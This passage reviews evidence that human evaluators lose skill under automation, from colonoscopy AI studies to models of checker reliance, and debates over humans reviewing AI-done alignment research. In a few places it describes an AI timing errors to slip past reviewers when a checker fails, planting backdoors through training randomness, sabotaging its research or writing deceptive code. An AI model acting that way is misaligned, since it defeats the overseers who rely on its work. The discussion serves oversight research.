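| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The six-point fall seen in examinations without AI is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true fall could be between about 2 and 10 points. Inexperience can't explain it, because all 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged about 28 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, but these are rare, so the study could have missed a moderate decline.

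A before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The patients may also have differed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether the doctors were rushing.

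In the last row of the table, doctors who had the AI's help found adenomas slightly less often than they had without it a few months earlier, although that difference could be due to chance. If the AI was helping, either the doctors lost enough skill to cancel the help, or something else, such as a heavier workload or a different mix of patients, lowered both later rates, with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect from these numbers that randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working without it. The study had no group of centres that went through the same suspension without adopting AI, which would have helped to show whether the doctors had lost skill.

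Even if the AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. Budzyń and colleagues think people who get used to an assistant may become less motivated and less focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. A doctor who has got into the habit of waiting for a mark on the screen might recover as soon as someone points this out, but one who can no longer recognise a flat, pale adenoma needs retraining.

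In one of several published replies to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call the change "skill reallocation". They argue that doctors practise less of what a tool does reliably and attend more to other things, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. They recommend scheduled practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. Budzyń and two co-authors answered that they had meant their study to generate hypotheses, and called for trials.

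### Studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Norway in which 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI system, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more, because this doesn't require a laboratory report.

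| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Neither group changed reliably between the first phase and the last, so Pedersen and colleagues report no lasting gain or loss of skill.

This result is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is consistent with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. The AI also had no measurable effect on these doctors' performance while they had it. They may never have relied on it, in which case their results don't show whether reliance weakens skill.

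The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Among the experienced Norwegians, examinations in the last phase took place on average four months after those with the AI, long enough for old habits to return. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the AI is removed. An evaluator who regularly uses an AI assistant and loses it for a day is in a situation closer to that of the Polish doctors.

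Other studies agree with the Norwegian one but have their own weaknesses. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre. Doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline, and those who started with good rates improved. However, the researchers included developers of the AI system, and doctors can improve over three years for many reasons. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that trainees who learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies, but their retrospective study included only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence on skill loss after exposure to AI in only one study, the Polish one.

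### Pilots and programmers

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 2014 simulator study by Stephen Casner and colleagues. The study found that airline pilots who relied on cockpit automation had kept their manual control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that flying by hand requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position. The paper also cites an older review of research on disused skills, which found that people lose skill at cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy faster than at physical ones. This is discouraging for evaluators, whose work is almost entirely cognitive.

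Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience. In a 2016 study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, recent flying predicted the quality of a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. If evaluating AI is similar, an organisation can't assume veterans will be able to step in just because they were once good at the job.

New evaluators may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), had programmers learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those who had the assistant understood the library less well on average, but those who stayed mentally engaged while using it still learned. Gan and Gan point out that this experiment tests how people acquire a skill, not how an established one decays. Acquiring the skill may be the more urgent problem for a company that trains reviewers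 on the job.

### Why a better checker leaves less human skill

Skill can also decline because an organisation reasonably decides to pay for less of it. Li Gan, an economist, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a mathematical model of that decision.

In their model, people look for one kind of error, such as a particular security flaw in code. They have evidence from three sources: what anybody could notice without special training, their own trained skill, and an automated checker. Gan and Gan measure all three in the same unit, so that they add up:

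evidence = 0.25 + skill + checker

The 0.25 is what an untrained person contributes. The share of errors that people catch is

errors caught = Φ(√evidence − 1.645)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, falls below x. The number 1.645 keeps false alarms at 5% of sound items. Without this limit, an evaluator could catch every error by rejecting everything. An untrained person with no checker catches Φ(0.5 − 1.645), or about 13% of errors.

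The square root and the curve of Φ produce diminishing returns. Take an evaluator whose skill rises from 1 to 2. The formula gives these catch rates:

| Checker's contribution | Skill of 1 | Skill of 2 | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the checker is down) | 29.9% | 44.2% | 14.3 |
| 2.25 (a weak checker) | 58.9% | 68.3% | 9.4 |
| 16 (a strong checker) | 99.4% | 99.6% | 0.2 |

With a strong checker, the extra unit of skill adds almost nothing until the checker fails. In Gan and Gan's illustration, a checker that works now has a 3% chance of being down in the next period. The extra unit's expected gain in that period is therefore about 9.5 points with the weak checker (0.97 × 9.4 + 0.03 × 14.3) and about 0.6 points with the strong one.

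Skill costs money to keep because it shrinks by 15% each period unless the organisation replaces what is lost, either by training people or by letting them do some work by hand that the AI would do faster. The organisation weighs these costs against the harm from missed errors over all future periods, and stops paying when another unit of skill would cost more than it saves. A better checker reduces what each unit saves, so the organisation keeps less skill.

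Gan and Gan calculated where this leads after the checker has worked without interruption for a long time. Their middle checker contributes 6.25.

| Checker's contribution | Skill kept | Caught while the checker works | Caught when it first fails | Caught ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

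The organisation with the strongest checker drops all routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker first fails, the organisation's people do little better than untrained people. Most of the gap closes within ten periods because the organisation immediately starts rebuilding skill.

This organisation loses skill even though it bears all the harm from missed errors and foresees the loss. Over the long run, across working and failed periods, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest checker. During failures, it misses 41.3% and the other misses 23.0%. The strong checker is the better choice if an error does the same damage whenever it happens. An organisation that bears only part of the harm keeps even less skill. With the middle checker, people in an organisation that bears 30% of the harm catch 23% of errors at the start of a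 failure, compared with 50% if it bears all of it.

The average is a poor guide if errors cluster in the bad periods. A faulty software update, for example, might disable the checker and introduce errors at the same time. An AI trying to get something past its reviewers would also do best to wait for such a moment. Gan and Gan don't model an AI that chooses its timing, but they note that requiring a minimum standard of detection in every period protects against bad timing, while minimising average harm does not. A standard for one kind of error still doesn't protect against an attacker who switches to another kind.

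In the illustration, requiring people to catch at least half the errors whenever the checker fails adds no cost with the two weaker checkers, because those organisations already keep enough skill. With the strongest checker, it adds about 15% to total costs. The requirement costs more with a better checker because the organisation would otherwise let more of its skill lapse.

### Where the model could fail

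Gan and Gan chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any workplace. The direction of the result depends on human skill and the checker being substitutes, meaning that more of one makes the other less useful. A checker that raises subtle questions only an expert can answer would instead make expertise more valuable. Within the model, the two can also reinforce each other when the organisation limits false alarms to less than about 2.3% and catches fewer than half the errors.

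The model also assumes that people make full use of the checker's evidence and that their mistakes are independent of the checker's. Raters in several experiments deferred to an AI's wrong verdicts, so real teams probably catch fewer errors than the formula predicts while the checker is working. Gan and Gan suggest measuring the difference by testing people with the checker, people without it, and the checker alone. If the combined score falls short of what the two separate scores add up to, either people are deferring too much or their evidence overlaps with the checker's.

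The calculations start from the moment somebody notices that the checker has failed. If it misses a new kind of flaw and nobody notices, evidence is lost in the same way, but nobody starts rebuilding the skill. Regularly scoring the checker on fresh cases would reveal such misses.

### How much skill to hold in reserve

An organisation might plan to retrain its people when the checker fails. Gan and Gan calculate how much skill the organisation needs at that point for the plan to work.

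Suppose the task requires a skill level of 1, people lose 10% of their skill each period, and training started on the day of the failure first helps four periods later. People's existing skill must then stay at 1 or higher for the decisions made on that day and in the next three periods.

| Periods since the failure | Starting with a skill of 1 | Starting with a skill of 1.372 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.372 |
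| 1 | 0.900 | 1.235 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 1.111 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 1.000 |

A team that exactly meets the requirement on the first day falls below it in the next period. To still have 1 after three periods of loss, it must start with 1 / 0.9³, or about 1.372. In general,

starting skill = required skill / (share that survives each period)^(L − 1)

where L is the number of periods before new training helps. The exponent is three in the example because the new training has arrived by the fourth period.

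The reserve the team needs grows quickly with the delay. If training took eight periods, the team would need 1 / 0.9⁷, or about 2.09. If it lost 15% each period, it would need 1.63 even with the shorter delay. Training already under way reduces the reserve needed. In the original example, trainees due to add 0.2 in the next period would lower it from 1.372 to about 1.15. The calculation leaves out the possibility that checking by hand during the failure also keeps people in practice.

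For safety work, the required skill may be very high. To catch 90% of errors without the checker, evaluators in the illustration would need a skill of 8.31, about 3.4 times what the organisation with the middle checker keeps. To catch 99%, they would need 15.5. Gan and Gan do not conclude that people should always keep this much skill. An organisation can instead postpone decisions, suspend the service, keep a second checker, or accept more false alarms. With the strongest checker, letting people reject 20% of sound items instead of 5% raises the share of errors caught at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6%.

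Measuring the reserve takes many test cases. An organisation can turn the checker off and test reviewers on new items with known answers, some containing planted errors. With 100 flawed and 100 sound items, the result has a standard error of about 0.8 units of skill, while the middle organisation would lose only 0.37 units in a period without practice. The test could therefore show that a team is far below a high standard, but it would not detect the decline from one period to the next.

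Gan and Gan propose an experiment that would avoid the main weakness of the Polish study. Teams would receive a checking tool at different times, in random order, and researchers would test everyone without the tool before and after. Changes that affected all the teams at once, like the suspension of a screening programme, would show up in teams that did not yet have the tool.

### Rules that set a minimum

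Some regulators already require professionals to stay in practice.

| | Minimum practice | Test of the skill |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear reactor operators | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter | Operating test every year |
| US airline pilots | Three take-offs and landings in the aircraft type within 90 days | None in this rule |
| Overseers of high-risk AI in the EU | None | None |

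The reactor rule is the most useful model for evaluators. It requires 56 or 60 hours of shifts a quarter, and an operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty. Ordinary shifts give little practice with emergencies, so operators also rehearse specified abnormal events every year, on a simulator where necessary. A similar rule for AI evaluators might require a minimum amount of unaided review, a yearly test on planted errors, and supervised work for anyone who falls behind. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on how many errors people must be able to catch, whereas hours only measure attendance.

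The airline rule counts take-offs and landings, which exercise the handling skills that Casner's pilots had mostly kept, but it barely covers the thinking skills that had declined. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient in manual flight and had limited means of finding out how often they practised it.

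In medicine, professional advice has only begun to address how to keep skills that automation makes idle. *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* (Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, 2025) gives the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. Doctors should be competent in standard procedures before they use AI, and hospitals should monitor detection rates before, during and after its introduction. A hospital might stop using the AI if performance suffers. The society sets no minimum number of unaided examinations, and its recommendations are based on expert opinion because there were too few prospective studies to grade.

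Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act cover the competence of people who use or oversee AI systems, but they don't set a test, a minimum amount of practice, or a way to show that someone who was competent last year still is. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers should be able to spot anomalies, interpret the system's output, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily), and override or reverse a decision. Article 26 tells organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, in its original wording, asks developers and users of AI systems to make sure their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy".

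Article 4 began to apply on 2 February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Most contractors who rate chatbot answers for training would fall outside these duties because they are not overseeing a high-risk system in use.

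### Practising on purpose

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that organisations should plan for the loss of skill when they introduce AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. They summarise the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". This claim is stronger than the colonoscopy evidence supports, and some of their other evidence is weak support for it, such as users' own reports of losing concentration and early brain-recording results from people who wrote essays with AI. However, many of their proposals would be sensible even if the effect were small.

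One recommendation is that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. Organisations could also rotate staff between assisted and unassisted versions of the same work. In either case, an evaluator would read some code or agent records without a critique and look for problems that nobody had pointed out. This also produces the unaided judgments that an organisation needs to estimate what its AI critic misses.

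Another proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is for evaluators to record their own view before they see the AI's, mainly so that the AI's answer doesn't anchor their judgment. This also gives them some practice. In the GPT-3.5 chat study, however, committing to a view first didn't make up for missing knowledge. A milder version of the proposal lets evaluators decide whether and when to see the AI's output.

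Organisations could test evaluators by planting known errors in an agent's output. Someone who misses them might need a break, different work or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of inattention, such as reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complicated. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance, and that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. Reviewers who know what planted errors usually look like may learn to look for those and overlook others. CriticGPT had a similar weakness after training on planted bugs.

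Such measures depend on the employer wanting careful reviews. Mitchell and colleagues therefore advise against productivity targets that reward approving as much as possible, and against letting people review work they would benefit from approving. Practice without the AI also slows the work down, and an organisation that bears only 30% of the harm, like Gan and Gan's, may be unwilling to pay for it. Users may resist too. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

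One of the three objections they also answer is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a web page is much easier than following a plan with many steps while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The Norwegian results give the objection some support, since doctors there showed no clear loss of skill after using AI. But those doctors were looking for the same kinds of polyps throughout, while an evaluator faces new kinds of failure with each new model.

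Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but doubt that people read explanations closely and note that explanations can be wrong. The over-reliance in the fact-checking study gives some support to their reply.

The remaining objection is that well-aligned systems will need little oversight, and that training on human preferences will produce them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this training depends on the same human oversight it is supposed to reduce. Tired or out-of-practice reviewers approve plans because the writing is smooth, developers treat the approvals as success, and the next model learns to write smoother plans. Mitchell and colleagues would have developers train on approvals only after checking them against independent measures of how attentive the reviewers were.

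## Plans in which people evaluate alignment research done by AI

Some AI developers want AI systems to do alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and want people to review the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, sets out such a plan in three parts:

1. Train AI systems on human feedback.
2. Train AI systems to help people evaluate AI outputs.
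3. Train AI systems to do alignment research, which people then review.

OpenAI included the second part because it expected people to struggle with evaluation tasks such as finding every flaw in a large codebase, and worried that models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. Its main remedy was recursive reward modelling, in which people train AI assistants on smaller evaluation tasks and use them to help judge larger ones. For example, an evaluator who hasn't read a book can judge a summary of it with the help of AI-written summaries of its chapters. OpenAI also cited its critique experiment as evidence that such assistance works.

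The third part depends on the premise that "evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it", especially with an AI's help. OpenAI expected its researchers to spend more and more of their time reviewing AI's research, until AI systems did almost all the cognitive work.

OpenAI did not discuss what these reviewers would need to know, how new ones would learn it, or how experienced ones would stay in practice once they stopped doing research themselves. Its list of the plan's limitations includes the danger that AI assistance will amplify subtle biases or vulnerabilities in the assistant, but not a decline in the reviewers' own skill, which Gan and Gan's model predicts.

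### Leike's case for the premise

Leike defended the plan a few months later in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wanted to build an automated researcher that could make more progress on alignment than people can, and leave the remaining problems to it. People would not have to trust this researcher, because they could discard any work they couldn't rigorously evaluate. It could even leave flaws out of its critiques, provided people had some other way to find them, though Leike did not say what that would be.

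Leike argued that evaluating something is easier than producing it in many areas of life. Football spectators can tell who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Dietary supplements are an exception because buyers would need a laboratory to test them, and Leike noted that the market is often full of poor ones.

Leike's closest comparison to alignment research was peer review at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that has twice had two committees review the same papers. He estimated that a paper takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet the committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiments as evidence that peer review is unreliable, because a second committee would have rejected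 about half of the accepted papers.

Two review committees can agree about most papers even if each accepts only half of the papers the other accepts. Suppose each committee accepts 24 papers out of 100, and 12 of these are the same. They disagree about 24 papers and agree about 76. But two committees that each picked 24 papers at random would agree about 64, because both would reject most papers. The reviewers therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance, though by less than the 77% suggests. Agreement also doesn't prove that they were right, since both committees could overlook the same kind of flaw. Leike limited his claim to the task of writing a paper that NeurIPS accepts.

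He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and research by people would be in trouble too.

Leike acknowledged important exceptions. Writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a given scribble is yours. Code that an AI wrote to deceive its reviewers may be much harder to evaluate than honest code, particularly if running it would be dangerous, and he thought people might do better to rewrite such code from scratch. He also gave a hypothetical example in which a malicious AI plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible will miss it. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike said the question is whether such exceptions include the work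 people care about, and claimed that academic research, including alignment research, is not an exception.

### Flaws that reviewers do not know to look for

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks the main obstacle to delegating alignment research will be ignorance like the evaluator's in the backdoor example. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (Wentworth, 2023) starts with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink. The client doesn't see that the request makes no sense. An expert who wanted the client's money could deliver something that looked right and hide the problems.

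In Wentworth's example, a language model proposes a plan, and someone asks it whether people will be happy with the outcome. Colleagues examine the model's internals and find, correctly, that it is only predicting what text would normally follow such a question. Their boss concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and that they can trust its answer. The answer isn't trustworthy, though, because the model hasn't assessed the plan. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want to delegate alignment research to spot this mistake, and expects real mistakes to be subtler.

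Leike's plan relies on improving methods step by step, and Wentworth objects that people can't correct a failure they haven't noticed. Better user interfaces might prevent some mistakes, but their designers would have to know which ones to prevent. He therefore advises people who hope to delegate alignment research to become more expert in it themselves. He thinks that even partial expertise helps, and that it has to cover the alignment of systems much smarter than people, not only the methods that work on current ones.

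In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argues that buyers of ordinary goods have the same problem. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, he would usually find a defect he would have paid to avoid. He didn't know to look for the defect when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had little reason to fix it. One commenter replied that their own research into popular products had mostly turned up good features they hadn't known about. Neither offered a systematic count. Wentworth still thinks people have a significant chance of successfully handing most alignment work to AI, but he doesn't expect it to usually work.

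He also rejects the argument from formal problems such as sudoku. Solutions to problems in NP are quick to check by definition, so they can't show that checking is easy in general. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* gives a counterexample. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop.

One commenter replied that a client doesn't have to accept difficult cases. Someone who asked for a program that stops can reject any program that doesn't obviously stop. The commenter agreed that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but said that it is usually easy to confirm a hole somebody has pointed out, and that AI assistants could point out the holes. They had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople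 could quickly recognise the tricks once someone had explained them.

Wentworth answered that an adversary would look for tricks that fool both the reviewer and the reviewer's tests, and that people seldom notice when they have been fooled. Another commenter asked what people should do when the AI reports no more problems. Fixing every problem it finds is useful, but somebody still has to decide whether to believe that none are left.

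Much of this dispute is about the difference between confirming a flaw that a critic has described and noticing one that nobody has mentioned. A reviewer has to do both before approving alignment research.

Training could make unmentioned flaws harder to notice. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* objected that developers who select for research that looks promising to human reviewers also select for research that fools those reviewers. Leike accepted that developers can over-optimize any such measure of quality, but thought some measures would stay useful for a while.

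### Which research an experiment can settle

A reviewer has less need to anticipate a flaw if something else can expose it. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) divides research by how people evaluate its quality.

| Kind of research | Example in alignment | How people evaluate it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured score | Reducing how often a model flatters its users | They see whether the score improves |
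| Experimental science | Working out what a model's internal activations represent | They test predictions and run further experiments |
| Conceptual research | Devising an overall strategy for building superintelligence safely | They think and argue about it |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about research that experiments or formal proofs can settle, because scientists have a good record of evaluating it. He is more worried about conceptual research, because many long-running disagreements in philosophy and politics remain unsettled. Alignment researchers also disagree about which alignment work is good. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* gives the example of a 2021 debate between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky about how suddenly AI would advance. Many people who followed the debate could not tell who was right. Reviewers might likewise find AI-generated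 arguments of this kind reasonable without being able to tell whether they were correct.

Carlsmith's analysis also weakens Leike's argument from human research. When people evaluate a colleague's work, they usually have good reason to believe the colleague tried to do it well. They may have no such evidence about an AI, so they have to rely more heavily on the work itself. Researchers who can recognise each other's progress may therefore not be able to recognise an AI's.

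He proposes automating experimental alignment research first. AIs could then run many experiments on oversight methods and on ways of reading models' internals, which would help people evaluate conceptual research later. He is cautiously optimistic that experimental work is most of what people need to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. But he accepts that the case for such an AI's safety would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into a judgment of the risk. If the AI might be sabotaging its own research, he would trust its experimental work more than its conceptual work, because people have stronger ways to check experiments.

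Experiments partly answer Wentworth's objection. If a safety method fails a good test, people learn that it failed even if nobody foresaw why. But the test has to measure the right thing, and people have to draw the right conclusion from it. In Wentworth's example, the examination of the model's internals was accurate, but the boss wrongly treated the absence of deception as a reason to trust the answer. Conceptual mistakes like this can spoil research that looks entirely experimental.

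### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from an Anthropic fellowship programme, reports tests of AI agents on ten alignment failures for which people had already built benchmarks. The failures included deception, giving in to users' mistaken opinions, and following instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a training method that would reduce it in a small language model.

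The agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, trained the model for about 30 minutes per method and received a score for each attempt. They could see each other's results and build on them.

The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score after training − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

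For example, if a model's score rose from 40% to 85%, the method closed 45 of the 60 points between the original score and 100%, or 75% of the gap. The researchers then took the geometric mean of the results on three to five benchmarks for the same failure (the nth root of the product of n results). A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gaps on three benchmarks would score about 43%, compared with 63% for an ordinary average. An agent therefore couldn't get a high score by fixing the failure on some benchmarks and ignoring the others.

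The researchers disqualified a method if it clearly reduced the model's performance on any of three tests of general ability. They hid the test questions from the agents and had another copy of Claude check the code for shortcuts, such as training on benchmark data. They also tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, on models up to 4.7 times as large, and with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour.

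For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the extra benchmark, and it also did better in almost all the Petri tests. These results show that the agents reduced the failures, but not that they eliminated them. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and human researchers closed 20%.

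The comparison with people is weaker than these numbers make it look. Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours each, but could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues say the comparison is not direct. They also found that giving some agents a human idea to start from did not improve the results.

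People mainly specified the task, deciding which failures mattered, which benchmarks measured them and how much loss of general ability was acceptable. These choices affected whether the methods worked more widely. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to other tests. Chen and colleagues suggest a similar division of labour for the future, in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the methods the agents find.

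The experiment provides little evidence about whether people can evaluate alignment research by reviewing it, because the winning methods were those with the best automatic scores. The researchers chose these problems partly because they could be scored automatically, and left out harder ones such as scalable oversight. The agents wrote a short paper about each method so that people could understand it, but a copy of Claude checked whether the paper matched the code. The benchmarks would also miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to measure.

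An earlier project had the same strength and limitation. Anthropic reports that its agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Kirgis and colleagues classify this project, too, as one where an automatic score decided success.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions for which there was no such score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One question was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing credits and access to the web, where the answers were not available. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would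 a conference submission.

| Authors' rating | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Both papers were clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help and began with ideas similar to those of the original authors. But they rejected hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they put together by hand or generated artificially, then presented these weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

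The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, as instructed. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later identified. The agents usually added caveats when they should have redesigned the research. The reviewers' criticism was useful, and OpenAI's plan relies on AI criticism of this kind. But a reviewer that rejects every draft may simply be strict, and someone still had to decide which criticisms were fatal.

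The authors could do this because they had spent months on the same question and understood what an adequate answer required. They could tell when the agent had chosen unsuitable data or drawn a conclusion that its evidence didn't support. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an ordinary reviewer with a few hours might not be able to establish whether an AI's finding was correct, new and useful. Even the authors needed days for their reviews, which is one reason the study covers only two papers.

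This complicates Leike's comparison between 1,000 hours of writing and 12 hours of reviewing. The researchers reviewed the agents' papers in far less time than the research had taken, but they had become good reviewers by doing that research. If they only reviewed AI work for several years, they would have to judge new questions without that preparation.

One weakness of the study is that the authors knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they found nearly all the same failures, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. But both papers were badly written and had serious problems that the authors could recognise, so the study doesn't show whether they would have caught a subtle flaw in a clear and convincing paper, which is the harder test for OpenAI's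 plan.

### Human intervention at OpenAI

OpenAI has since moved towards the kind of automated researcher it described in 2022. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it said that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the system and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

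Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. These tasks succeeded partly because a person helped, so they don't show what the agents can do alone. An intervention could be anything from granting access to a file to noticing that an agent had misunderstood the task, and the figure doesn't show which was more common. It also leaves out cases where an agent needed correction and nobody noticed.

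To set priorities, a person must understand the purpose of the research well enough to choose between problems. In 2022, Leike wrote that setting priorities was probably the part of his team's work he would least like to hand to models whose alignment was in doubt. Reviewing finished papers gives people little practice at it, because someone has to choose the problem before an agent can start work.

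## Plans built on amplified oversight and debate

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan, sets a more precise target for human evaluation than OpenAI's 2022 plan did. It defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. People could rule this out if they knew everything the AI knew when it produced its outputs and always judged those outputs correctly. Nobody can do this for everything an AI does, so the plan sets a target for one output at a time. A person's feedback on an output should be as good as it would be if they understood all of the AI's reasons for that output and could reflect without limit.

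Real evaluators fall short on both counts. Someone judging a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, may not know why the move is good. Shah and colleagues want AI systems to supply the reasons, for example by having two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's outputs. This leaves the person "the relatively easier task of evaluating the highlighted flaws".

One example is a legal contract of several thousand pages, written by an AI. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it. A second AI finds a suspicious passage of a few lines, and a person quickly decides whether it is a flaw. That decision requires knowing what the client wanted, which the person can't learn from the passage itself.

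The method suits flaws found in one place. If the contract lacks a clause that lets the client leave early, the second AI has no lines to highlight and can only claim that the clause is missing. In a debate, the first AI could disprove this by quoting the clause if it existed, so a judge can settle the matter once somebody has raised it. Some of an AI's reasons may be impossible to put into an argument, such as patterns it has learned from a very large dataset. An evaluator who rejects every output that lacks a convincing explanation would then reject some good ones.

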